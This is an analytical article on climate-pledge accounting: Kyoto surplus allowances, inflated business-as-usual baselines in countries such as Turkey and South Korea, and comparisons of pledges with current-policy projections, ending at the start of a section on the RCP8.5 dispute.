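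Nitric acid plants emit nitrous oxide, a powerful greenhouse gas, and a plant earned credits for emitting less than a baseline. France had few allowances to spare and set strict baselines for these plants. Morel and Shishlov report that Ukraine, which had a surplus, used the least strict baseline it could.

Russia and Ukraine issued more than 90 per cent of all ERUs, many of them in a rush at the end of the period. Researchers at the Stockholm Environment Institute concluded that about 80 per cent of the projects were of low environmental quality and that JI had raised emissions by around 600 million tonnes, according to BusinessGreen's *Kyoto protocol's carbon credit scheme 'increased emissions by 600m tonnes'*. For about 97 per cent of projects, governments verified the savings themselves, without UN oversight. More than a quarter of the credits went to projects to prevent fires in coal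 waste heaps, mostly in Ukraine. Vladyslav Zhezherin, one of the researchers, doubted that some of the projects physically existed.

The extra emissions occurred mainly where companies used the credits. A European power station that bought an ERU could emit one more tonne, and if the project behind the ERU had cut no emissions, global emissions rose by that tonne. Almost two-thirds of the credits ended up in the European carbon market, where the researchers thought they might have undone 400 million tonnes of cuts. These figures also depend on a counterfactual, because the researchers had to judge which projects would have gone ahead without the credits. An error of some tens of millions of tonnes would not be surprising, but it would not account for most of the extra emissions.

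### Carrying the surplus forward

Countries could also carry over all their unused AAUs to the next period, whereas the Protocol capped the carry-over of JI and Clean Development Mechanism credits at 2.5 per cent each of a country's original allocation. Unlimited carry-over of AAUs was meant to reward governments that cut emissions early, but it applied equally to surpluses that arose because a country's economy had collapsed.

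Before the 2009 Copenhagen climate talks, Den Elzen and colleagues modelled how surplus allowances would affect developed countries' pledges. The more ambitious pledges would together cut emissions to 19 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020. If countries could use and sell the old surplus freely, the real cut would shrink to 13 per cent. If governments cancelled both the old surplus and the new surplus that the pledges would create, the cut would grow to 21 per cent.

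The model also showed that a glut of allowances hurts the sellers. With the surplus on the market, the carbon price would have fallen to $5 a tonne, and Russia and Ukraine would have earned $11 billion. If governments had cancelled the whole surplus, the price would have been $24 and the two countries would have earned $12 billion. They would have earned the most, $19 billion, by giving up the old surplus and selling only the new one.

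Den Elzen and colleagues nevertheless thought that cancelling the surplus against Russia's will might drive it out of the agreement. One of their compromises was a reserve that Russia could not sell but could draw on if its economy grew faster than expected.

At Doha in 2012, governments agreed that a country could still use its own old surplus without restriction, but could buy old AAUs from others only up to 2 per cent of its first-period allocation (Carbon Market Watch, *Empty targets*, 2019). To prevent a new surplus, the Doha Amendment also removed any part of a country's allocation for 2013 to 2020 that exceeded eight times its average annual emissions from 2008 to 2010.

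The second rule would have removed over two-fifths of Ukraine's allocation. Ukraine's pledge of 24 per cent below 1990 levels would have given it 5.70 billion AAUs. According to the UNFCCC's *Annual compilation and accounting report for Annex B Parties* (2023), that was 2.43 billion more than eight years of emissions at the recent average. But the amendment took effect only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered, and Ukraine had still not accepted it as of August 2023.

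Russia took no target for the second period. Victor and colleagues had predicted that it would leave when its surplus ran out, perhaps as early as 2011. But it left with about 5 billion AAUs in its account, which suggests that the lack of buyers mattered more than the lack of allowances.

In 2019 Carbon Market Watch counted 14.1 billion first-period AAUs still in existence, but not all of them were surplus. Ukraine's 4 billion were nearly its whole allocation, so about half of Ukraine's units corresponded to emissions that had already occurred.

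### The case for the surplus

To come into force, the Protocol needed ratification by countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of industrialised countries' CO2 emissions in 1990, and after the United States pulled out, it could not reach that threshold without Russia. A target set at its 1997 emissions level might well have kept Russia from ratifying. The surplus was probably not its only reason to ratify, though. Morel and Shishlov note that Russia ratified only in 2004, arguably in return for European support for its bid to join the World Trade Organization.

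The fall in emissions was also real. Closing a steelworks has the same effect on the climate whether the cause is a carbon tax or bankruptcy, and surplus allowances add nothing to emissions unless someone uses them. Lost production also accounted for only part of the fall. Between 1990 and 2010, industrial output in the formerly communist countries fell by 15 per cent, while industry's direct emissions fell by 45 per cent. Morel and Shishlov attribute roughly 70 per cent of that reduction to lower emissions per unit of output. They cannot say how much of this improvement came from better equipment, cleaner fuel or a shift towards lighter industries, but "hot air" is a misleading name for it, because the improvement was real even though the target had done little to bring it about.

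Finally, the revenue could have paid for further cuts. In the middle scenario of Victor and colleagues, the surplus was worth up to $170 billion, more than the $117 billion due to be invested in the entire former Soviet energy system over the same five years. They suggested tying the money to projects such as pipelines that would carry Russian gas to Asia, where it could replace coal. They doubted this would happen, since Russia and the United States both opposed any such condition. They expected the money to reach private hands and make corruption worse.

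Russia required JI developers to reinvest their carbon profits in energy efficiency, and the Green Investment Schemes imposed a similar duty on governments. But the sums were small, and one source with experience of regulating Ukraine's JI market told the Guardian that participants saw it as "a corruption mechanism". The argument from revenue is sound only if somebody can make the seller spend the money as promised.

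### The same risk under the Paris Agreement

Article 6 of the Paris Agreement lets one country pay for emission cuts in another and count them towards its own NDC. If the seller's target lies above its business-as-usual emissions, it can sell cuts it never made, as under the Kyoto Protocol. It then has a reason to keep its next target weak, because a stricter one would leave it fewer tonnes to sell.

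Carbon Market Watch reports estimates of 18.7 to 28.3 billion tonnes of hot air in the first NDCs for 2021 to 2030. The low figure combines the strictest reading of each target with the highest business-as-usual projection, and the high figure does the reverse. Between 50 and 73 countries had some hot air, and Russia had the most, about a fifth of the total.

Russia still measures its pledges against its 1990 emissions. Its Kyoto limit was 100 per cent of that level. A 2013 presidential decree set 75 per cent for 2020, the first NDC set 70 per cent for 2030, and the second NDC, submitted in September 2025, sets 65 to 67 per cent for 2035. In percentage terms, the sequence shows the "increasing ambition" that Russia claimed in its first NDC, and the newest target "exceeds the previous one", which is the official line reported by Interfax (2025).

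The Climate Action Tracker puts Russia's 2035 target at 2.11 to 2.31 billion tonnes, excluding forests. Russia's emissions were 2.04 billion tonnes in 2022, according to Russian figures in Milov (2025), *The Ecology of Authoritarianism*, a highly critical account of the country's environmental policy. Emissions could therefore rise by 3 to 13 per cent from that level without breaking the pledge. The Russian newspaper Kommersant called the tightening "symbolic", citing an estimate by the country's main industrial lobby that emissions were already at 63 per cent of the 1990 level.

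The pledge is looser still because its target counts the carbon that forests absorb. Russia recently revised its inventory, which lowered its reported net emissions for 2021 from 53 to 44 per cent of the 1990 level. The revised figure for 2022, a year with few forest fires, is 31 per cent. By that measure, Russia could double its net emissions and still meet the 2035 target. The revision may contain real improvements in the data, but the uncertainty is very large. Victor and colleagues found estimates for the early 1990s that ranged from a large absorption of carbon by Russia's forests to a net release. That range is about as wide as their largest estimate of the Kyoto surplus.

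Some estimates suggest that Russia would have to cut emissions substantially to reach its target if forests were left out. A European Union database that Milov cites puts Russia's emissions at 2.67 billion tonnes in 2023, up from 2.40 billion in 2020. The energy consultancy Enerdata, in *Russia sets weaker 2035 GHG emissions target*, likewise reports that emissions in 2023 were only 14 per cent below their 1990 level. But the pledge counts forests, and the Russian government compiles the inventory it will use to report whether it has met the target.

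## Baselines that governments write for themselves

Russia's Kyoto surplus came from an allowance it had negotiated with other governments. Under the Paris Agreement, a government with a baseline target can create a surplus by raising its BAU projection, which increases the amount the country may emit. No other government has to approve the projection.

*Projecting Emissions Baselines for National Climate Policy* (Clapp and Prag, 2012) counted eight countries without Kyoto targets that had made pledges of this kind, including Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and South Korea. The paper, written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, found no standard international guidance on how to draw up a national baseline.

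### Building a projection

Most projections start from the Kaya identity, which takes its name from the Japanese economist Yoichi Kaya:

emissions = population × (GDP ÷ population) × (emissions ÷ GDP)

Population and GDP cancel out, so the equation is true by definition. It is useful because forecasters can project the three terms separately. The last term, emissions intensity, usually falls over time as machines become more efficient, cleaner fuels replace coal, and services replace heavy industry.

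A hypothetical country had 50 million people in 2015, a GDP of $10,000 per person and emissions of 4 tonnes per $10,000 of GDP, so it emitted 200 million tonnes (Mt). Its forecasters expect the population to grow by 1 per cent a year and emissions intensity to fall by 2 per cent a year. The table gives their projection for 2030 under two assumptions about growth in GDP per person.

| Projection for 2030 | Growth of 3% a year | Growth of 5% a year |
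|---|---|---|
| Population | 58 million | 58 million |
| GDP per person | $15,600 | $20,800 |
| Emissions per $10,000 of GDP | 2.95 tonnes | 2.95 tonnes |
| Total emissions | 267 Mt | 357 Mt |

Two extra percentage points of annual growth, compounded over fifteen years, raise the projection by a third. Some economies have grown that fast for that long, so nobody could call the higher assumption absurd in advance. If the government adopts it and pledges 25 per cent below BAU, the target is 267 Mt, which is what the country would emit without any effort to cut emissions if growth turned out to be 3 per cent.

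The example exaggerates a little, because a faster-growing economy tends to replace old equipment sooner, which would lower its emissions intensity. A government can also inflate its baseline by assuming that intensity will fall more slowly. With 3 per cent growth and an intensity that falls by 1 per cent a year instead of 2, the projection is 311 Mt.

Forecasters preparing a real baseline usually work sector by sector and must decide which gases to cover, which year to start from and which existing policies to count. Clapp and Prag point out that politics as well as technical judgment can influence these decisions. Even without political pressure, the results can vary widely. Several institutions used different models to project Mexico's emissions, and their baselines differed by more than 60 per cent for 2020 and more than 80 per cent for 2030, partly because they did not all cover the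 same gases.

### A check on Indonesia, Iran and Turkey

To find out whether an official baseline is unusually high, an analyst needs projections that use the same method for every country. *A unified modelling framework for projecting sectoral greenhouse gas emissions* (Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma, 2024) provides these for 173 countries, which account for 99 per cent of world emissions outside land use.

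They divided each country's emissions into five sectors (energy production, industry, transport, buildings and agriculture) and applied the Kaya identity to each. For population and GDP, they used the "middle-of-the-road" storyline from the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, adjusted in the early years to match International Monetary Fund forecasts. The model projected the remaining factor, emissions intensity. They estimated how it had changed in the past with income, population, age, education and the growth of cities.

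Most countries have only a few decades of data, which is too little to estimate so many relationships reliably. The two economists therefore used a Bayesian method. It started by assuming that each country follows the worldwide pattern for the sector, then adjusted the estimates only as far as the country's own data justified. They then ran the projection thousands of times with different plausible estimates. The middle result is the median projection, and the spread gives an uncertainty band.

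The official 2030 baselines of Indonesia, Iran and Turkey are all more than 50 per cent above the model's median. If a baseline is 50 per cent too high, a country can promise a cut of up to a third without doing anything. Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma conclude that all three countries might beat their unconditional pledges without substantial changes in policy or technology. The gap exists even though the model projects growth in these economies. In its projection, Turkey's emissions more than double between 2018 and 2050, from around 600 Mt to 1,300 Mt.

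The comparison is better treated as a warning than as a measurement. It covers three countries that the economists selected, plus Mexico in a supplement, so it can't show how common high baselines are. It also leaves out land use. That omission matters little for Turkey, whose forests absorb roughly 50 Mt a year, but a great deal for Indonesia, where clearing forests and peatland is a major source of emissions.

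The uncertainty bands are also too narrow, as Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma acknowledge. They fixed population and GDP in advance, so the bands reflect only uncertainty about emissions intensity. But a government is likely to disagree with them about economic growth, and if its finance ministry sincerely expects a boom, its baseline could fall far outside the bands.

Governments and modellers may also mean different things by business as usual. The model extends past trends in emissions intensity, which partly reflect past climate policies. A government may leave such policies out of its baseline to show what they achieve. Its figure will then be higher than the model's, even if it agrees with the modellers about everything else.

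The economists tested the model's forecasts over four years, but the comparison with official baselines runs twelve years past the end of their main data. When they supplied the model with GDP figures for the pandemic recession, it estimated that the European Union's emissions fell by 9.1 per cent in 2020, close to the 8.8 per cent that the European Commission reported. This suggests that the model works well when given accurate GDP figures, which nobody has in advance.

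### Inflation or honest error?

A government with a baseline target has a motive to inflate its baseline, but that does not prove it did so, because forecasters without that motive also make large errors. All six scenarios that Victor and colleagues used for the Kyoto surplus overestimated Russian emissions. The highest was about 50 per cent too high, roughly the size of the gap for Indonesia, Iran and Turkey, and the lowest was about 11 per cent too high. The comparison is rough because the scenarios covered only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. The experts behind them had no target to protect, but they were too hopeful about the Russian economy.

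Governments are also often optimistic about their own economies for reasons unrelated to climate talks. Forecasting weak growth for the next fifteen years would make a finance minister unpopular. An official baseline can therefore be too high because the climate ministry took its growth figures from the national development plan.

If governments made only honest errors, some would probably still set their baselines too low, and at least one seems to have done so. Governments would probably also correct their baselines once the data contradicted them. Turkey and South Korea have both revised their pledges several times, but their records differ sharply.

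### Turkey

Turkey set out its baseline in 2015 and resubmitted the same pledge in 2021, when it ratified the Paris Agreement. It has since announced a stronger target for 2030 and a new one for 2035. All the figures in the table include land use.

| Pledge | Baseline | Promised cut | Resulting target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 target, as of 2015 and 2021 | 1,175 Mt | up to 21% | about 930 Mt |
| 2030 target, as of 2023 | 1,175 Mt | 41% | about 700 Mt |
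| 2035 target, as of 2025 | 1,109 Mt | 466 Mt (42%) | 643 Mt |

Turkey's 2023 update nearly doubled its promised cut, to 41 per cent below baseline, and lowered the target by well over 200 Mt. Climate Action Tracker's *Türkiye* notes that the government kept its 2015 baseline, even though emissions had grown far more slowly since 2012 than that baseline assumed. A country can meet a 41 per cent target without effort if its baseline is at least about 70 per cent higher than its emissions would be anyway. Turkey's baseline is probably that high, since the Climate Action Tracker expects the country to beat both the old and new targets comfortably under existing policies.

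The government's new business-as-usual baseline puts emissions in 2035 at 1,109 Mt, which is lower than the figure it still uses for 2030. Unless it expects emissions to fall without any new effort, it has lowered its forecast for the 2035 target but kept the old forecast for the 2030 target.

Even the lower figure looks implausible. Turkey emitted 459 Mt in 2018, the reference year, and 483 Mt in 2023, so emissions grew by about 1 per cent a year. To reach 1,109 Mt in 2035, they would have to grow by about 7 per cent a year from 2023. The pandemic held emissions down for part of the earlier period, and climate policy may have done so too, but neither seems likely to explain a difference that large.

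Outsiders can't check the government's reasoning because it has not published any. In the Republic of Türkiye's *The Second Nationally Determined Contribution (NDC 3.0)* (2025), a footnote defers the assumptions and sectoral projections to the country's next transparency report, which the Climate Action Tracker expects by the end of 2026. Meanwhile, analysts have to make their own assumptions. To remove land use from the 2030 target, for example, the Climate Action Tracker had to assume that forests would absorb as much carbon as in a scenario Türkiye had prepared for its previous pledge.

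The Turkish government defends the new target as both more ambitious and realistic. The Directorate of Climate Change's *Türkiye Submits Its Second Nationally Determined Contribution to the United Nations* (2025) calls it the "highest-possible level of mitigation" in line with the country's development goals. The 2035 target is indeed lower in tonnes than the 2030 target. The evidence also doesn't prove that officials inflated the original baseline, since many people in 2015 expected Turkey to keep growing fast. It is harder to excuse the government for using the same figure again in 2023, when it had eight more years of data.

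### South Korea

In August 2009, a South Korean presidential committee proposed a 2020 emissions target of 21, 27 or 30 per cent below BAU. Relative to the country's 2005 emissions of 594 Mt, these options amounted to an 8 per cent rise, no change and a 4 per cent cut, according to The Korea Times (2009). Industry called the goal too ambitious, but the government chose the strictest option.

South Korea then tightened its target further. In 2012 it lowered its BAU projection for 2020 from 813 to 776 Mt and kept the promised cut at 30 per cent, so the target fell from 569 to 543 Mt. Climate Action Tracker's *South Korea Country Report* (2015) describes South Korea as the only country to have tightened its pledge by correcting its baseline downwards.

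Emissions from 2010 to 2012 turned out to be above the corrected baseline. Safety scares at nuclear plants then led power companies to burn more coal and gas. Analysts at Thomson Reuters Point Carbon forecast that the industries in the country's planned carbon market would emit about 430 Mt by 2020, 31 per cent more than the government expected, as McGarrity reported in *Surging emissions lead South Korea to query climate targets*. The analysts thought that industry would force the environment ministry to raise its baseline.

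Industry had a direct interest in the figure. Eco-Business' *S.Korea risking sky high carbon prices, worry for exports* reports that the baseline would determine the emissions cap for around 400 of the country's largest firms. The ministry nevertheless refused to change it. When the Republic of Korea submitted its Paris pledge in 2015, the BAU figure for 2020 was 782.5 Mt, less than 1 per cent above the earlier figure. The submission named the model and the main factors behind the projection, including population, GDP, industrial structure and the oil price, but not the growth rates.

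The government also relaxed the target by postponing it. In June 2015 it published four options for 2030, ranging from 585 to 726 Mt, all above the 543 Mt it had promised for 2020. The Korea Times (2015) quoted critics who said the government had given in to big business. It then chose a stronger target than any of the four, 37 per cent below a baseline of 851 Mt, or 536 Mt. But the following year it replaced the 2020 target in law with the 2030 one, as Climate Action Tracker's *Pledges And Targets* (2019) records. The promised cut had risen from 30 to 37 per cent, yet the country now had ten more years to reach almost the same level of emissions. The government had also planned to buy 11.3 percentage points of the cut abroad, which would have left domestic emissions at about 632 Mt, the same as under one of the four options. In 2018 it lowered the share from abroad to 4.5 points, which left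 about 574 Mt at home.

South Korea's 2030 baseline does not look inflated. BusinessGreen's *South Korea's INDC* projected emissions on the assumption that carbon emissions per unit of GDP would keep falling by 0.9 per cent a year, as they had since 2000. They would then be 371 tonnes per million dollars in 2030. The pledge required about 206 tonnes, which is 44 per cent lower and so a deeper cut than the 37 per cent the government calculated from its own baseline.

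South Korea emitted 649 Mt in 2020, according to Enerdata. This was 20 per cent above the abandoned target but 16 per cent below the baseline that critics had called too low. The 2020 figure doesn't show whether the critics were right, because the pandemic and the country's climate policies had both reduced emissions by then.

In December 2020 South Korea's government dropped the baseline and promised to cut emissions to 24.4 per cent below their 2017 level of 709 Mt, which left the target at 536 Mt. The Republic of Korea's *Submission under the Paris Agreement* called this kind of target "more predictable and transparent". Climate Action Tracker's *South Korea* (2021) points out that the old target was already absolute in practice, because the government had stated its baseline in tonnes, and that the new one was no more ambitious. In 2021 South Korea raised its target to 40 per cent below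 the 2018 level, or 437 Mt.

### What a revision does to a pledge

The effect of a new baseline depends on how the government worded its pledge. Suppose the invented country's government starts with the 357 Mt baseline, then lowers it to 267 Mt after learning that growth is slower than expected.

| Wording of the pledge | Target before the revision | Target after the revision |
|---|---|---|
| 25% below BAU | 267 Mt | 200 Mt |
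| 89 Mt below BAU | 267 Mt | 178 Mt |
| No more than 267 Mt | 267 Mt | 267 Mt |

Turkey's 2035 pledge combines the last two wordings by including both a cut of 466 Mt and a limit of 643 Mt. If the government lowered the baseline to 1,000 Mt in its next transparency report, the cut would give a target of 534 Mt, while the limit would still be 643 Mt. The pledge contains no rule for deciding which target would apply.

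*Accounting for baseline targets in NDCs* (Vaidyula and Hood, 2018), a later paper for the OECD and the International Energy Agency, identifies two reasons a government may update its baseline. It may have new assumptions about what drives emissions, such as economic growth, or better methods of measurement. An update for better measurement is usually harmless if the government changes the baseline and the inventory together. If a country discovers that its landfills leak 5 Mt more methane than it thought, its reported emissions will rise by that amount, and the target will become harder to meet for no good reason unless the baseline rises too.

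New assumptions about growth are more open to abuse, especially late in the period. By 2029 a government will know fairly well what its 2030 emissions will be, and it could then choose a baseline that puts its target just above them. The carbon trading allowed by Article 6 of the Paris Agreement increases the incentive to do this, because a government that raised its baseline could sell the resulting surplus to another country.

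### The case for baseline targets

South Korea had no emissions target under the Kyoto Protocol when it made its 2009 pledge. In its report to the UNFCCC, the government argued that its goal matched the "substantial deviation from the baseline" that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had indicated for such countries (Republic of Korea). It is reasonable to ask this of a country whose emissions will grow for some time whatever it does.

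Baseline targets can also protect a government from uncertainty about growth. In the invented country, a fixed limit of 240 Mt requires a 10 per cent cut from business as usual if growth is slow, but a 33 per cent cut if growth is fast. A cautious government might refuse that risk and set a limit of 321 Mt instead, which is a 10 per cent cut if growth is fast. But if growth is slow, that limit leaves it with 54 Mt of hot air. A promise to stay 10 per cent below business as usual requires the same proportional cut in both cases.

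A baseline target protects a country against unexpected growth only if the government recalculates the baseline to reflect actual growth. Otherwise the target is a fixed limit, and the country still bears the risk that faster growth will make it harder to meet. South Korea adjusted its baseline once, before the target year, and Turkey has kept its 2030 baseline unchanged since 2015. Neither had a rule that tied the baseline to growth, so neither got the main benefit of a baseline target. The drawback of such a rule is that total emissions are higher if the economy booms.

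For the poorest countries, the form of the target may not matter much. King and van den Bergh found that absolute targets generally led to lower emissions than baseline targets, even among countries with similar emissions per person. But in the fifth of countries with the lowest emissions per person, emissions were projected to rise by 64 per cent with absolute targets and 63 per cent with baseline targets.

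### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is to forbid any change to a baseline once a government has submitted it. This prevents a convenient revision in 2029, but it also preserves any exaggeration or unlucky forecasting error in the first version. Turkey's 2030 baseline has this problem because it has been fixed for more than a decade.

It would help more if governments published the growth rates and formulas behind their baselines, because anyone could then put in the actual GDP and population figures and see how much of a change in emissions came from the economy. Clapp and Prag proposed two tiers of guidance. The basic tier would encourage transparency and let governments choose their methods, and the second would give more detailed instructions to countries with the staff to follow them. They acknowledged that more detail does not necessarily produce a better baseline. Herold (2018),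 in *Accounting for baseline targets*, preferred a single set of procedural rules. Governments would have to follow agreed criteria for updating a baseline and report any new assumptions, but they could keep their own methods.

Independent reviewers could then compare each baseline with outside projections such as those of Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma. The disagreement over Mexico suggests that reviewers could challenge a baseline that requires emissions to grow seven times as fast as they have recently, but could not say with confidence that another government's figure is 10 per cent too high. The reviewers would also need to be independent of industry, which in South Korea wanted a higher baseline.

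Absolute targets avoid most of these problems, because nobody needs a baseline to check whether a country has met its target. The Climate Action Tracker recommends them for every country, and the Paris Agreement encourages developing countries to move towards economy-wide targets over time. But a government can derive an absolute target from an inflated baseline and then stop mentioning the baseline. Analysts would still need a counterfactual to judge how ambitious the target is, and they would have less information to construct one.

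King and van den Bergh suggest a more modest reform, under which governments could keep their preferred form of target but would have to restate it as a change from a recent year. Turkey's promise of a 42 per cent cut would then be restated as a 31 per cent rise from 2023, based on figures from the University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability (2026).

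## Pledges compared with projections of current policy

Analysts who distrust a government's baseline can make their own projection of its emissions under the policies it has already adopted. NewClimate Institute in Germany, the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria have done this every year since 2014 for 25 major emitters, which account for about 80 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions.

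### How the institutes build a projection

*Progress of major emitters towards climate targets* (Dafnomilis, Hooijschuur et al., 2025) counts a policy as adopted if it is a law, an executive order or something equivalent. It leaves out plans and strategies that have only been announced. A minister's promise to close coal plants, for example, would count only once a law or equivalent instrument set the closing dates. The cut-off date for policies was July 2025.

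PBL starts from a model of the world based on the "middle-of-the-road" storyline, with no new climate policy, and adds each country's policies. NewClimate starts from published scenarios, such as those of the International Energy Agency (IEA), and calculates the effects of individual policies. IIASA supplies the figures for forests and other land.

A current-policy projection estimates future emissions, but it doesn't show how much of the change is due to policy. Suppose a model projects that, without climate policy, a country will get 30 per cent of its electricity from renewables in 2035 and its other power plants will emit 70 million tonnes (Mt). A law requiring 50 per cent renewables lowers the projection to 50 Mt. If solar panels then become so cheap that the model projects 50 per cent even without the law, the current-policy projection is still 50 Mt, but the law no longer reduces emissions.

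Each country's range reflects differences between models and between assumptions about how well policies will work. For the European Union, the low end is based on EU-level policies taking full effect, and the high end on the policies that member states have adopted.

Some of the assumptions are generous to governments. IIASA's modellers set a carbon price high enough for each land-use policy to reach its goal on time, in effect assuming that the policy succeeds. Where a country has no policies for the years after 2030, PBL assumes that the existing ones continue, so a carbon price stays at its 2030 level. Projections can also change without a change in policy, as South Africa's did in 2025 because PBL had updated its energy data and technology costs.

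### Results for 25 major emitters

Dafnomilis and colleagues call a country on track if its whole range of projected emissions lies below its target, and off track if the whole range lies above. If the range straddles the target, they say the country could be on track. They make a small allowance for near misses, so Morocco counts as on track. The table shows the results for the unconditional 2030 targets.

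| Result | Countries |
|---|---|
| On track (9) | Australia, Ethiopia, India, Indonesia, Iran, Morocco, Russia, Türkiye, Viet Nam |
| Could be on track (6) | China, European Union, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Thailand |
| Off track (9) | Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, Japan, South Korea, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States |

The first nine would meet their targets if they carried out their existing policies. Egypt, the remaining country, has only a conditional target and is on track to meet it. Fourteen of the 25 had submitted or announced a 2035 target by mid-October 2025. China, Russia and Türkiye are on track for theirs; Australia, the EU and Morocco could be; and the other eight are off track.

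These verdicts are not very stable. Australia and Indonesia were both off track for 2030 in the previous year's results (summarised in PBL, 2025). A year later both were clearly on track, although none of the 25 countries had strengthened its 2030 target in between. Australia's verdict changed partly because forecast emissions from land use were lower.

### Emitting less than the pledge allows

A country overachieves when it emits less than its pledge allows, which can mean that its policies are strong or that its pledge is weak. For this reason, *Greenhouse gas mitigation scenarios for major emitters* (Nascimento, Kuramochi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier edition of the same study, presents its results as a measure of progress and does not rate the targets' ambition.

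Overachievement is large enough to distort the world total. Hooijschuur, den Elzen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The new NDCs for 2035* that the new unconditional pledges would bring world emissions to between 51 and 51.5 billion tonnes in 2035. They replaced the pledges of countries such as China, India and Russia with current-policy projections, which were lower. If they had taken every pledge literally, the total would have been 6.0 to 6.8 billion tonnes higher, or about 57 to 58 billion, which is more than the world is projected to emit under current policy.

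The substitution is reasonable because a country that has built solar farms is unlikely to burn extra coal just to use up its allowance. It would be less reasonable if governments relaxed their policies or sold their unused allowance to other countries.

The collapse of Russia's emissions after 1990 easily explains its overachievement. China is a harder case. It promised to have 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar power by 2030 and passed that figure by 2025. Dafnomilis and colleagues project that its emissions will fall by 10 to 20 per cent between 2021 and 2035, while its new pledge is a cut of 7 to 10 per cent from their peak. The pledge looks weak by this test, even though China has greatly expanded clean energy. Its target in tonnes is also uncertain, because the pledge doesn't say how high the peak will be.

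### Which policies belong in the counterfactual

The EU pledged to cut its emissions by at least 55 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, and passed a package of laws called "Fit for 55" to meet that target. Nascimento and colleagues found that these laws, together with a plan to replace Russian fuel, could halve the EU's emissions between 2015 and 2030. Hooijschuur and colleagues find that the EU's 2035 pledge is roughly in line with current policy. By that measure, the 2035 pledge adds little, largely because the EU acted on its 2030 pledge.

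Analysts could avoid this by leaving out every policy that a country adopted because of an earlier pledge, but that creates a different problem. Two invented countries, A and B, would each emit 150 Mt in 2035 with no climate policy. A passed laws to meet its first pledge, and B passed none.

| Emissions in 2035 | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| No climate policy | 150 Mt | 150 Mt |
| Current policy | 110 Mt | 150 Mt |
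| New pledge | 100 Mt | 120 Mt |
| Cut from current policy | 10 Mt | 30 Mt |
| Cut from no policy | 50 Mt | 30 Mt |

Compared with projections of current policy, B's pledge looks three times as demanding as A's, even though B would emit more. A's pledge would have looked more demanding if A had delayed its laws until after making it, so a government that cares about its reputation has a reason to wait.

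The no-policy baseline removes that incentive, but it lets A keep getting credit for old laws. Suppose A passes the laws needed to reach 100 Mt and then pledges to emit 100 Mt in 2040. If emissions without any policy would have grown to 160 Mt by then, A gets credit for a 60 Mt cut even though its pledge requires no new laws. The baseline also becomes less credible with each round of pledges, because modellers have to imagine an economy without twenty or thirty years of legislation.

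One solution is to move the cut-off date forward with each pledge and count each cut once. A's first pledge gets credit for the 40 Mt cut from 150 to 110 Mt, and its second for the 10 Mt cut from 110 to 100 Mt. The current-policy projection is then the right baseline for the new pledge, and the no-policy projection for the two pledges together. The date should fall before the government starts preparing the pledge. Otherwise, a law passed in preparation for the pledge will count as something that would have happened anyway.

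This still assumes that the first pledge caused the first laws. Nascimento and colleagues observe that some governments use pledges to drive new policy, while others just state what their existing measures will achieve. The name "Fit for 55" is good evidence that a pledge shaped the EU's laws, but it is much harder to tell how much a pledge contributed to the growth of China's solar industry.

### The United States

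In December 2024 the Biden administration pledged to cut US emissions to 61–66 per cent below their 2005 level by 2035. The research firm Rhodium Group had projected that year that existing policies would deliver a cut of 38–56 per cent. *Taking Stock 2025* (King, Kolus et al., 2025) lowered the firm's projection to 26–35 per cent, after Congress cut back clean-energy tax credits and the Trump administration began repealing emissions rules.

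| Year of projection | Projected cut by 2035 | Further cut needed to meet the target |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 38–56% | 5–28 percentage points |
| 2025 | 26–35% | 26–40 percentage points |

The lowest emissions projection under current policy in 2025 was higher than the highest projection a year earlier. The target had not changed, but it now looked far more demanding. When pledges are compared with current policy, a government can make an old pledge look more ambitious by repealing its climate laws.

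The firm also revised its assumptions about the economy, trade and data centres' electricity use, so policy was not the only change. To isolate part of the policy effect, King and colleagues ran a version of each scenario that kept the main emissions rules. Emissions in 2040 were 600 to 800 Mt lower in these versions, at 35 to 53 per cent below 2005 levels instead of 26 to 41 per cent. This difference does not include the effect of losing the tax credits. Dafnomilis and colleagues estimate that all the rollbacks together would raise emissions by about 1.5 billion tonnes a year by 2035.

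The ranges are narrower than the real uncertainty. In *Taking Stock 2026*, Kolus, King and colleagues (2026) base their high-emissions case on cheap oil and gas, clean technology that stays expensive and fast economic growth. Their low-emissions case assumes expensive fuel, cheap clean technology and more ordinary growth. They chose these combinations by judgment and attach no probabilities to them. All the cases use the same forecast for data centres, because varying it could obscure the effects of the other factors. Analysts' highest and lowest forecasts of data-centre demand in 2030 differ by more than the total electricity use of California and Florida. *Taking Stock 2026* projects an emissions cut of 27 to 41 per cent by 2040, or 21 to 35 per cent if forests and other land absorb less carbon.

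Both editions also count some repeals that were not yet final. In 2025 King and colleagues assumed that the government would repeal its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, which it did in February 2026. The 2026 edition nominally covers policy as of June but assumes that the standards for power plants and for methane from oil and gas will also be repealed. These are sensible predictions, but they depart from Dafnomilis and colleagues' rule for new policies, which excludes a plan until a government adopts it. Anticipating repeals but not new laws raises projected emissions and makes every pledge look harder to meet.

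The federal government has since abandoned the target and left the Paris Agreement, so the target came to look most demanding when the government was no longer trying to meet it. Hooijschuur and colleagues treat the pledge as inactive and use current policy for the United States instead. States and cities are still working towards the target as far as they can, according to the Center for American Progress' *Nationally Determined Contributions* (2025). The country will also leave the UNFCCC on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations notice *United States of America* (2026).

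### The dispute over RCP8.5

The fiercest argument about global baselines is over RCP8.5, a scenario climate modellers published in 2011. Its world CO2 emissions triple by 2100, and coal use grows fivefold. The 8.5 refers to the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. Many researchers came to call the scenario business as usual. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, say that its designers meant it as a worst case, at around the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then available. Some other no-policy scenarios had emissions as low as those in RCP4.5, a much milder pathway.

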